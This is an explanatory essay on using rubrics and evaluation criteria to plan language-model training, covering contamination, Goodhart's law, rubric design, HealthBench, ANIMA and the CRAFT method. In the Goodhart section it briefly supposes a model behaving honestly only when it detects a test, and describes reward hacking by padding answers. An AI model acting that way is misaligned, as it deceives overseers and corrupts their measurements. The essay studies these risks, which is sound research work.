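# Using evaluation criteria to specify training data, and the risk of optimising for the benchmark

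## How a test can become a plan for training

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. Developers train the model further to shape that text, then test it, often by checking its answers against written criteria. Each criterion is one explicit requirement that an answer either meets or fails. Developers now also use criteria to plan the training. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace this practice to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which written principles guided an AI's feedback on answers.

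One criterion might read "says when the evidence is weak". Suppose a patient asks whether a herbal remedy relieves back pain, and the only trial had twenty participants. An answer that mentions how little such a trial can prove meets the criterion. An answer that simply recommends the remedy fails it. A developer can put that one line to work in four ways:

- Scoring answers: count how often the model meets the criterion.
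- Prompting new examples: if the model often fails, write more questions where the evidence is thin, with answers that admit it.
- Filtering examples: collect a pile of candidate answers and train only on those that meet the criterion.
- Rewarding answers: let the model write its own answers during training, and make the ones that meet the criterion more likely.

Scoring doesn't change the model, but prompting, filtering and rewarding all push it towards whatever the scoring will later count. That is useful if the criterion is a good guide to what the developer wants from the model. Here the developer presumably wants the model's confidence to match the evidence, and a sentence about a small trial is only one sign of that.

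### What a test consists of

A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule, which developers and researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks also influence the direction of research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes how a neural network's 2012 win on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, set off the deep learning boom.

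A scorer can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer, but the patient's question has no single right answer, so the scorer needs a rubric, a set of weighted criteria. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this type for law and finance, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria from 182 professionals. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10, positive for things a good answer does and negative for faults. One category, "Handling Uncertainty", is similar to the criterion about weak evidence. It covers stating assumptions, asking clarifying questions or setting out alternative scenarios.

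The score for one answer is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a rubric for the patient's question might have three criteria: "states that the only trial was small" (+8), "advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts" (+4) and "recommends a dose" (−6). An answer that meets only the first and third criteria scores (8 − 6) / (8 + 4), or about 0.17. An answer that meets both positive criteria and doesn't recommend a dose scores 1. The model's overall score is the average over all prompts, or zero if that average is negative.

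When there are thousands of answers, another language model, called the judge, usually decides whether each criterion applies. Akyürek and colleagues measured how closely candidate judges agreed with human experts on 101 tasks, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge they chose, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 0.60 with the experts, and the experts scored 0.59 with each other. The judge was therefore about as good as a second expert, but at this level of agreement a fair share of individual verdicts were open to dispute.

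### How criteria enter training

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The developer supplies prompts with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers, word by word.

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies prompts and a way of scoring answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. With a rubric, the reward is typically a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. According to Shan and Shao, developers typically combine this reward with a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

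In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of rubric for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, they had several models answer each question, discarded answers that scored below a threshold and kept the best of the rest. If no answer passed, they dropped the question. For reinforcement learning, they used the rubric score as the reward. They tested the trained model on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their starting model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B-Base, scored 22.8. Fine-tuning on the filtered answers raised the score to 44.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.3. OpenAI's GPT-5, a far larger model, scored 67.2.

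Some of the small model's medical gain may be skill at writing the sort of answer that rubrics favour, so the result does not establish that it had become the better doctor. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions scored by plain accuracy, the same training with rubrics raised the base model's score from 38.8 to 58.5, still far below GPT-5's 85.7.

When a rubric supplies the reward, it applies to every answer the model writes during training. A gap between the rubric and the intended behaviour therefore has many more chances to affect the model than when the rubric is used once, to filter examples before fine-tuning starts.

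Criteria can also be used more loosely, to decide which skills new training examples should cover. In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran models on PRBench, grouped the criteria by the skill each one tests, and identified the skills with low pass rates. Another model then wrote new practice questions for those skills, and a separate model supplied the answers.

### How close the training data come to the test

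The meaning of a score after training depends on how closely the training data resemble the test, and there are roughly five degrees of closeness. In the table, the test item is the patient's question about the herbal remedy.

| Training data contain | Example | What a high score still shows |
|---|---|---|
| The test items | The patient's question itself, with a good answer | That the model absorbed these answers; little about other questions |
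| Paraphrases of them | The same remedy and the same trial, in other words or another language | A mixture of recall and skill that the score cannot separate |
| New items in the same format | Another patient, another remedy, the same layout and style of rubric | Skill at this type of question |
| New items under the same criteria | An investor asks about a forecast that rests on two quarters of sales | That the model meets the criterion in unfamiliar settings, as the judge reads it |
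| Only the underlying principle | An essay on why confidence should match evidence | That the model turned a general idea into behaviour nobody demonstrated |

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close paraphrases of them, in the training data. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared three fine-tuned copies of one model on six benchmarks. The first copy was trained on 15,000 clean examples and averaged 42.5%. The second was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of all six benchmarks, and averaged 53.3%. The third was trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%. A few thousand copied items therefore produced more than half of the improvement that came from eighty times as much clean data. The effect of contamination was uneven. It raised the score on one 2025 mathematics competition from 21.7% to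 40%, but did not change the score on another.

Paraphrases are harder to reason about because they can also raise scores on questions the model has not seen. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment with MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems, in which 500 semantic duplicates (items with the same meaning in different words) made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. The duplicates also improved results on other items from the same benchmark, so deleting the duplicated items from the test would not fully repair it. Contamination can also happen without any intent to cheat. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the developers checked their own training data and removed matches to 6% of the benchmark questions.

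A different and common practice is to train on new items in the same format. *Rubricon* (2026), a typical case, randomly split 1,704 HealthBench prompts into 1,204 for training and 500 for testing. The model never trained on the 500 test prompts, so a better score on them reflects learning rather than recall. But both sets came from the same pool, and the same judge model scored responses in both training and testing. A gain could therefore come from better medical advice, familiarity with HealthBench questions, or habits that this judge scores highly.

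Researchers disagree about what counts as contamination. *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) includes four levels: exact questions, paraphrases, similar types of problem, and similar patterns of reasoning. That seems too broad for planning a curriculum, since a student who practises similar types of problem is studying. It is more useful to keep "contamination" for copies and paraphrases, and to call the rest "training on the test task", which means training on the kind of material a benchmark tests without using its items. Such training may be sensible, but it narrows what the benchmark can show about anything outside its format.

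A developer can also keep the training data and change the test. A test is held out if its prompts, criteria and results were not used to make or choose the training data. Gupta and colleagues diagnosed weaknesses on PRBench but measured improvement on 13 other legal and financial benchmarks, so familiarity with PRBench's questions could not explain the gains. A test is out-of-distribution if it differs from the training examples in kind, not just in wording. A random split like the one in *Rubricon* keeps the test prompts out of training but leaves them in distribution.

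As it gets more specific, material about a principle gradually becomes material about criteria. Shan and Shao treat a constitution (a list of principles for all prompts) and a rubric for a single prompt as the same object at different levels of generality. For example, "match confidence to evidence" can be narrowed to "says when the evidence is weak", and then to "states that the only trial was small". The closer the training stays to that last form, the less we can infer from a good score about whether the model follows the general principle.

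### Goodhart's law

The general worry about training on criteria is older than language models. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 paper on British monetary policy reprinted in a 1984 collection, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the most quoted version in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which discusses audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

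Neither wording explains why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms.

Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect that occurs when a measure M equals the goal G plus random noise. Picking the answer with the highest M favours both high G and lucky noise, so the chosen answer's G tends to fall short of its M. If goal and noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer two points above average on the measure is, on average, only one point above average on the goal. In model training, for example, *Autorubric* (2026) reports the best of ten saved versions of a model on the same 81 prompts used to choose it, so part of its gain from 0.756 to 0.795 is probably luck.

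In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary answers, those with more caveats may well be more careful, but a model trained hard enough to add caveats can end up hedging every sentence. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, compares extremal Goodhart to extrapolating beyond one's data and says it is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the behaviour changes sharply.

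Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but training on a reward that favours length produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent that manipulates the measure to serve its own goals. For example, a model that could tell tests from ordinary use might admit that its evidence was weak only when it was being tested. The 2022 paper describes its own models as too weak for adversarial strategies, but calls it entirely plausible that later systems would be capable of them.

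*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this grouping on the grounds that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use. The first objection is fair as history, but the distinction matters in training because the remedies differ. A fresh set of prompts will expose a checkpoint that scored well by chance, but not padding that the judge rewards, which requires a different judge or a different kind of test. Padding is a simple case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the intended behaviour.

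In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large mismatches between measure and goal are (the tail of the discrepancy). Applied to rubrics, this means that a criterion that is slightly wrong about most answers may be safer to train on than one that is right about nearly all of them but gives top marks to a few terrible ones, since reinforcement learning may find the terrible ones.

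None of this makes it a mistake to train on criteria. Goodhart's law describes how a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it, but a model can improve a good deal before the measure stops being useful. Two separate questions can be tested. The first is whether clear criteria measurably direct training, so that a model trained towards "says when the evidence is weak" does so more often than it would have after the same amount of other training. The second is whether the test still measures anything once the criteria have shaped the model.

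## Writing criteria clear enough to train on

A criterion can direct training only if different readers apply it in roughly the same way. If two doctors disagree about whether an answer "is caring", the judge has to choose an interpretation, and training then pushes the model towards that interpretation even if the developer meant something else. Most of the work of writing criteria is settling such questions before training starts.

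The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the intended behaviour in plain words.
2. Split it into requirements that a reader can check in the answer itself, one per criterion.
3. Add penalties for faults that would spoil an otherwise good answer.
4. Set the weights.
5. Have people and the judge grade the same answers separately, then rewrite the criteria on which they disagree.

For the second step, Akyürek and colleagues gave the professionals who wrote PRBench a short list of rules. Each criterion must cover one thing, be plainly true or false of an answer, and contain all the information a grader needs. Together, the criteria must cover everything in a perfect answer without repeating one another. Criteria need to be self-contained because the judge may not see the user's question. In *Rubricon*, for instance, the judge sees only the answer and a single criterion. That judge can't apply "Names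 the controlling statute" unless the criterion also gives the statute.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts' complaints about 85 rubrics into nine types of fault. The examples below are adapted from the paper.

| Fault | Task | Faulty rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Summarise a study | Points for being "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
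| Nothing to check against | Add up 30 invoices | "Totals are correct", without the totals |
| Bundled requirements | Summarise an article | Ten points for being clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
| Missing criterion | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Points for tone and grammar only |
| Too rigid | Write code to read a data file | Points only for using one particular library |
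| Wrong objective | Write a haiku about winter | At least five academic citations |
| Redundancy | Write an essay | Clear writing, scored three times in different words |
| Easy to game | Make a recommendation | At least ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Wrong weights | Advise whether to keep a software freeze | Five points for the file name, one for the right advice |

When a requirement is hard to split, it helps to write the grading rule into the criterion. *Health-SCORE* (2026) does this for missing information. The grader checks whether the answer either asks for the key missing context or gives conditional advice that clarifies the next steps, and marks the criterion as met only if every step of the check passes.

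Weights are harder to check by eye. Aich and colleagues borrowed a measure from personnel psychology, the content validity ratio, in which a panel votes on whether each criterion is essential. If n of N panellists vote yes, the ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), so four votes out of five give 0.6 and two give −0.2. Of 60 expert-written rubrics, 48 allowed a comparison between these ratios and the weights. In 10 of those 48, less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. On average, an answer could also fail the essential criterion with the lowest weight and keep 95% of the available score. However, the panel consisted of five expert personas played by GPT-5.5, so some of the 10 mismatches may come from the model misjudging which criteria are essential. A developer could run the same vote with real specialists.

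Asking a model to proofread the rubric seems to be a poor substitute. When Aich and colleagues planted known faults in clean rubrics, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the right diagnosis 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as free of faults.

### Rewriting "is caring"

Suppose a man tells a medical assistant that he was diagnosed with type 2 diabetes last week and hasn't told his wife. The developer wants the reply to be caring.

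*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of which parts of empathic communication people can grade consistently. Three experts rated 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support, using 21 questions from four frameworks, three already published and one new. Agreement, measured by a form of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, was high for acts that are easy to see in the text: 0.77 for giving practical advice, 0.76 for exploring the other person's experiences and 0.69 for encouraging them to say more. It was only 0.29 for whether the reply communicated an understanding of those experiences.

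The pattern has exceptions. Experts also agreed fairly well on whether a reply would make someone feel "understood" or "validated". But their answers to eight of the nine questions in that framework overlapped so heavily that they were probably recording one general impression several times. So a general impression can be reliable, but a developer can't tell from it which part of the reply to change.

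A trainable version might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the man has not yet told his wife and may find it hard | +5 |
| Asks at least one question about how he is coping or what he needs | +3 |
| Suggests one next step that fits the details he gave | +2 |
| Makes a claim that contradicts the clinical guidance supplied to the judge | −4 |

The rubric leaves out a good deal. A reply can meet all three wanted criteria and still sound like a customer-service script. The rubric also doesn't cover whether the question comes at the right moment, or whether the assistant remembers the answer ten messages later. The third criterion reflects one side of a dispute that "is caring" would have left the judge to decide. One of the frameworks that Kumar and colleagues used counts practical advice as support, while another treats unsolicited advice as a fault.

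### Turning the criteria into a score

A rubric with penalties needs a rule for combining them with the rewards. One option is the normalised score:

score = (weights of wanted criteria met + weights of unwanted criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring their signs)

Of two possible replies to the man with diabetes, Answer A acknowledges his difficulty and suggests a fitting next step, but asks him nothing. Answer B does all three, but also tells him never to eat fruit again, which contradicts the guidance. The weights add up to 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. Answer A earns 5 + 2 for the criteria it meets and 4 for avoiding the false claim, so it scores 11/14. Answer B earns 5 + 3 + 2 but not the 4, so it scores 10/14.

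If the penalty weighs only 1, the total is 11. Answer A then scores 8/11 and answer B scores 10/11, so training would favour answer B despite its false claim. The two answers tie when the penalty is 3, the weight of the question that answer A left out. The penalty therefore sets how much warmth is enough to make up for a false statement. Working through a few such pairs before training would help the developer check whether these trade-offs look right.

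HealthBench's formula instead subtracts the weights of any penalties incurred and divides by the positive weights alone, as in the PRBench score described earlier. With the penalty at 4, answer A scores 7/10 and answer B scores 6/10. The two formulas always rank answers to the same prompt in the same order, because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other. However, an empty reply scores 0 under HealthBench's formula and 4/14 under the normalised one, which gives it credit for making no false claims.

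Akyürek and colleagues use the normalised version to compare categories of criteria, partly because some categories contain only penalties for a given prompt. Another advantage is that a penalty for "makes a false claim" and a reward for "makes no false claim" give identical scores. For overall scores they keep HealthBench's formula, which applies the floor of zero only to the average. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises any negative score for an answer to zero. That would be a bad choice for a training reward, because a dangerous answer and a useless one could both get zero, and the model would learn nothing from the difference.

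### Building and checking HealthBench

HealthBench shows how much work the procedure takes at scale. *Health-SCORE* reports that 262 physicians contributed over 11 months. The result was 5,000 conversations with 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

To check the grading, physicians marked whether models' answers met particular criteria, and OpenAI compared their verdicts with each other and with those of GPT-4.1, the model used as a judge. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these data, 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians, in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The judge's macro F1, which measures agreement from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed, was 0.709. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between the judge and physicians and among physicians.

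Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two graders answering at random at that rate would split on about 35%. So the physicians did better than chance, but by less than one might hope for in a test that also supplies training rewards. The verdicts cover only 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations, so they don't show how well physicians would agree on the thousands of criteria that were each written for a single conversation.

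The reanalysis suggests that better wording would do little to reduce disagreement. Criteria with more value-laden language produced more disagreement, but wording and length together explained only about 1% of it. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and differences between criteria for 15.8%, while nearly all the rest was specific to the case. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect.

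This suggests that once the criteria are decent, a developer gains more from repairing the prompts. For example, a physician can't say whether an answer "gives the right dose" if the conversation never mentions the patient's age. I don't think this shows that vague criteria are harmless, since consensus criteria have presumably had their worst wording removed already.

### How far to trust agreement figures

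High agreement between reviewers can be weak evidence that criteria are clear. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians reviewed criteria that a colleague had already edited. Their ratings matched 93.7% of the time, yet Cohen's kappa was close to zero. Almost every rating was "no issue", and if each reviewer approved about 97% of the criteria, they would match about 94% of the time by chance. PRBench's figure of 93.9% has a similar weakness because it is the share of criteria that a second expert approved on reading them. It is much easier for an expert to approve a finished criterion than for two experts to grade answers with it and reach the same result.

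Agreement also varies with the kind of criterion. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, physicians and GPT-5 agreed more on criteria that penalise faults (0.920 on a chance-corrected scale) than on criteria that reward desired content (0.768). False or dangerous statements may be easier to spot than sufficient explanations, but most answers also probably avoid most faults, which makes agreement on penalties easier to reach.

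Scores also depend on the judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that leading models gave different scores to the same responses using the same rubric. On one set of diagnostic cases, physicians and Gemini both gave an average of 74%, while GPT-5 gave 59%. No off-the-shelf judge matched the level of agreement among physicians on all five tasks. In *Rubricon*, three judges gave the same saved answers to HealthBench questions average scores of 0.74, 0.68 and 0.57, but all three ranked two trained models in the same order. Comparisons under one judge are therefore safer than absolute scores, although a judge that favours one model's style would distort a comparison too.

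Developers can build a better judge. The judge model built for *ClinConsensus* (2026), another Chinese medical benchmark, reached a macro F1 of 0.826 against physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.759 for a strict GPT-5.1 judge.

### ANIMA and its general criteria

Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation, whereas ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment) uses 13 general criteria across 26 questions to assess how a model reasons about animals. The nonprofit Sentient Futures and collaborators developed it, released it as AnimalHarmBench 2.0 and renamed it in 2026. The criteria include acknowledging evidence of sentience, giving priority to severe harms over minor ones, and avoiding unwarranted certainty. The judge applies whichever criteria are relevant to a question, and the score is the share of those that the answer meets. Because there are so few questions, Inspect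 Evals' *ANIMA* page recommends running each one at least five times.

The first version of the benchmark judged answers by their risk of harm. According to Sentient Futures' *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* announcement, that version penalised answers that could help with illegal acts, such as rescuing animals, and treated legal but harmful farming as neutral. A model could therefore score well by refusing to engage. The new criteria reward explicit reasoning instead, and the developers accept that this penalises short answers. The announcement gives no figures for agreement between the judge and human graders.

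*An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* tested whether the benchmark's scores match its stated aim of measuring how well models mitigate harm to potentially sentient creatures. The reviewer instructed Qwen3-32B to answer either as an "antispeciesist", who rejects discrimination by species, or as an orthodox follower of Descartes, who regards animals as machines without minds. If the scale worked as its 0-to-1 range implies, these personas should score near 1 and 0 respectively, but they scored about 0.84 and 0.56. The unmodified model, which praised a user's pigskin jacket, scored 0.79.

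The benchmark ranked the models correctly and detected a slight shift after a small amount of training. But the scores fall in a narrow range, and a score of 0.79 is far more reassuring than the model's answers. Presumably a Cartesian can still discuss trade-offs openly and admit uncertainty, and earn points for both. The reviewer also assumed that the 13 criteria cover everything that matters, and did not consider whether a moralising answer might put users off. The review therefore supports using ANIMA to see which way a model has moved, but leaves open whether a higher score means less harm to animals.

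One exchange under the announcement shows how people can dispute the criterion itself. Asked whether to save a farmed pig or a wild boar, a model chose the boar on the grounds that its loss would do more ecological damage. The judge failed the answer for prejudice. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that species often correlates with morally relevant traits, as with an octopus and a shrimp. Sentient Futures replied that the model had favoured the boar for reasons other than its ability to suffer. The judge had applied the criterion as written, since the criterion's full text lists wildness among the properties that should not count. The disagreement was about what the developers wanted, so a better judge would not have resolved it.

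### Rubrics written by models

Few developers can hire 262 physicians, so many have models write the rubrics. *Rubricon*, from October 2026, is an attempt to do this well. It starts with sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. A language model drafts five rubrics, and the method keeps the one whose criteria best separate the strong answers from the weak ones. It then looks for gaps, mainly by having a model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric might miss and an answer that meets every criterion. A reviewer model looks for what is still wrong with each answer, and the defects become new criteria. Finally, the method removes criteria that weak answers meet more often than strong ones, or that an evasive answer could satisfy. Each criterion gets a weight of 5, 3 or 1.

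To test the result, the researchers ranked eight models' answers to each question, once with the machine-written rubric and once with the expert one. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average over four benchmarks was 0.428, up from 0.364 for the selected first draft. It was 0.516 on PRBench and 0.388 on HealthBench. Rubrics from two experts would not produce identical rankings either, so the practical ceiling is below 1, but the HealthBench result is still far from showing that machine-written rubrics can replace those written by physicians.

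Although the rubrics were a weak guide to ranking eight decent answers, they were evidently still useful for training a small model. Rewarding a 9-billion-parameter model with them raised its score under physicians' criteria by 20.5% on the 500 questions kept out of training.

I see two problems with the method. It treats the stronger model's habits as the standard, so a criterion that rewards those habits for no good reason would be kept. Its pruning also suits comparison better than training. For a question about a severe peanut allergy, pruning removed the criterion that the answer should not reassure the user that the situation "can safely be managed at home", because weak answers could satisfy it too easily. This raised the correlation with the physicians' ranking on that question from 0.420 to 0.925. But a criterion that every current answer meets may still be worth keeping in a reward,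 because it guards against the model developing that fault later. *Rubricon* recommends that experts always review the rubrics.

### Does precision favour what is easy to state?

The main argument against precise criteria is that they reward whatever is easiest to write down. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that a rubric for creative writing fixes the qualities in advance, while a good story may succeed in a way nobody anticipated, and that adding up separate marks cannot reproduce the judgement that a work is right as a whole. The same applies to the man with diabetes, since the most caring reply to him might be two sentences with no advice.

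There is some evidence of this gap in medicine. *Rubricon* found that the answers physicians wrote for HealthBench do not score highly under HealthBench's rubrics. The physicians may have written in haste, or the rubrics may reward thoroughness that a good doctor would not bother with. In the second case, training on the rubrics would move a model away from how good doctors write.

The reply is that a vague criterion requires the same choices, but the judge makes them out of sight. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested part of this by taking rubrics away. Without one, the judge in effect had to answer the question itself, so its grades depended on its own ability. But nearly all the benefit of the rubric came from the official answer. When the judges kept that answer but lost the detailed criteria, nothing measurable changed. A long list of criteria may therefore be wasted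 effort for questions with a known answer. The case of the man with diabetes has no official answer, so without criteria the judge would have only its own idea of caring to go on.

I find the reply mostly convincing for training. The commenter who disliked the verdict on the boar could point to the sentence that caused it, and the developers could change that sentence if they came to agree. They couldn't do that if the verdict rested on a judge's private reading of "caring". But the reply doesn't address qualities missing from the list. To catch those, a developer needs some judgements of whole answers that are not used in the reward, such as nurses choosing which of two answers they would rather a patient received. If the rubric score keeps rising while the nurses stop preferring the newer model, the criteria are missing something.

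## Turning failed criteria into training examples

Once a developer has scored a model against a rubric, the failed criteria show where more training might help. Suppose the model says when the evidence is weak in only a third of the answers that call for it. The developer now needs examples that do this well, and there are three ways to get them:

- Writing new examples: a model or an expert invents questions that call for the missing behaviour, and answers them. This suits specific failures, because every example can concentrate on what went wrong.
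- Selecting existing text: a program searches a large collection for documents that resemble the test. This suits missing knowledge, which somebody has usually written down already.
- Filtering or rewriting answers: the developer keeps only the answers that meet the criterion, as Li and colleagues did for RubricHub, or has a model rewrite the ones that don't, as Anthropic has done. Filtering suits behaviour that the model already shows some of the time.

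If each of a model's eight answers to a question independently meets the criterion with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^8. That is 96% when p is a third, but only 8% when p is 1%. A developer who relied on filtering the model's own answers would therefore lose most of the questions on which the model needs the most help.

### Writing examples around a failure

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) sets out rules for a model that writes new examples from a failed one. Each new example should keep whatever caused the failure and change enough of the rest to be a genuinely new case. The rules distinguish three types. If the model failed the patient who asked about a herbal remedy tested on twenty people, they might look like this:

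| Type | New question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: the same correction applies | Does this fertiliser work? It did wonders for a neighbour's tomatoes | Says that one garden proves little |
| Negative: a similar question where the correction should not apply | Does the measles vaccine prevent measles? | Says yes, without hedging |
| Boundary: one key condition changes | A trial of 2,000 people found that a remedy works for a week. Is it worth taking for years? | Accepts the short-term result and says the trial can't settle the long-term question |

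Negative examples keep the model from learning to hedge about everything. A test with only questions that have little evidence behind them would not reveal this habit.

The rules also reject any example whose model answer is wrong or unsupported, even if its format is perfect. This is harder to check than it looks, because the generator can invent a small trial for its question and the answer can then treat that trial as real, which makes the example useless.

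### How CRAFT gets from criteria to examples

A developer with one failed answer can work this way by hand. With thousands of failed criteria, the developer has to decide which failures belong together. A low score in mathematics might come from choosing the wrong equation, making arithmetic mistakes or forgetting the units, and each fault needs different training examples.

CRAFT, which Gupta and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published in July 2026, sorts failures by criterion. It starts from the law and finance questions in PRBench, 1,161 in the version they used, and treats each pairing of a question with one of its criteria as a small test of a single skill. There are 20,443 such pairs. The method then has five steps:

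1. Describe the skill. For each pair, a language model writes a short description of what an answer needs to do, leaving out the details of the case. "Cites the controlling statute" might become "identifies the law that governs a dispute".
2. Build a tree of skills. The top two levels come from PRBench's own labels: the domain, then the category of criterion. Below that, an algorithm groups similar descriptions into small clusters. A language model then writes a shorter list of broader skills, assigns each cluster to one of them, and repeats the process until few skills are left.
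3. Score the tree. The model that needs training answers every question, and a judge marks each criterion as passed or failed. The score of each node (each skill in the tree) is the share of passes among all the pairs beneath it.
4. Choose the weak nodes. A search runs from the top of the tree downwards, at first accepting only nodes with very low pass rates, and relaxes the limit until it has enough. A node needs more than 30 criteria to qualify. Once the search accepts a node, it rules out everything directly above and below it, so that no failure counts twice.
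5. Write the examples. For each weak node, a language model writes 40 questions, guided by the node's description, some of its original pairs and the descriptions of neighbouring skills. After a filter removes near-duplicates, a stronger "teacher" model answers the questions. The target is 1,000 examples, or about 25 nodes' worth.

The depth of the tree depends on the amount of data. For a category with b clusters at the bottom and a target of t skills at the top, the method builds max(2, ⌊log₂(b/t)⌋ + 1) levels, including the top and bottom. With 64 clusters and a target of 8 skills, that gives four levels. Adding the two levels from PRBench's labels would make six, the depth of the tree that Gupta and colleagues obtained.

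The search in step 4 can stop at any depth because some weaknesses are broad and others narrow. One model may struggle with regulatory obligations in general, while another handles most of them and fails only on anti-avoidance rules in cross-border tax. Gupta and colleagues compared the flexible search with versions that always picked nodes from one fixed level. In law, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.6 and 40.1 after training with the two fixed levels, and 50.3 with the flexible search. The differences were much smaller for the same model in finance (42.3 and 42.9, against 43.1).

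The judge's mistakes affect everything in the tree, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. With a minimum of 30 criteria, chance also has a considerable effect on which skills are chosen. If a model's true pass rate on a skill is 40%, its measured rate on 31 independent criteria has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and criteria that share a question aren't fully independent. Picking the lowest of many such rates therefore wastes part of the training budget on skills that scored low by chance, an effect known as regressional Goodhart.

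### Targeting whole questions instead

The closest earlier method is *EvalTree* (2025), which builds a similar tree out of whole questions. A language model describes the ability that each question tests, and an algorithm repeatedly splits the questions into groups with similar descriptions. EvalTree calls a group weak only if a statistical test shows that the evaluated model's accuracy is below a chosen threshold, both on the whole group and on each sufficiently large subgroup. If a model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic operations, the search moves further down the tree and may find that the weakness is in abstract algebra.

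Scoring whole questions gives a coarser diagnosis, since a score can show that an answer was poor but not which part of it was missing. The practical advantage is that EvalTree needs only a score for each answer, not a rubric.

An apparent weakness can also be a fault in the test. When *EvalTree* analysed Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models such as Alpaca 13B on a group of questions about sensitive communication. The group contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied to models that refused. A developer who wrote training data to fix this apparent weakness would have taught the model to comply with toxic requests. It is therefore worth reading some of the failed answers in a weak group before writing any examples for it.

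### Did targeting by criterion help?

Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of choosing what the training examples cover: CRAFT, EvalTree and random sampling of questions from the same domain. The teacher, the number of examples and the training settings were the same for all three. They tested the trained models on the 13 held-out benchmarks, seven legal and six financial. These use multiple-choice answers, classifications, short extracts or numbers instead of PRBench's long written answers, so a model couldn't gain simply by copying the teacher's essay style.

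The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Domain | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Finance | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Finance | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Finance | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Finance | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Law | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Law | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Law | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
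| Llama-3.1-8B | Law | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |

CRAFT came first in seven of the eight rows and scored about 2.4 points higher than EvalTree on average across all eight. Most of that lead comes from two models in finance. EvalTree beat random sampling in only five rows, so targeting at the level of whole questions didn't reliably help.

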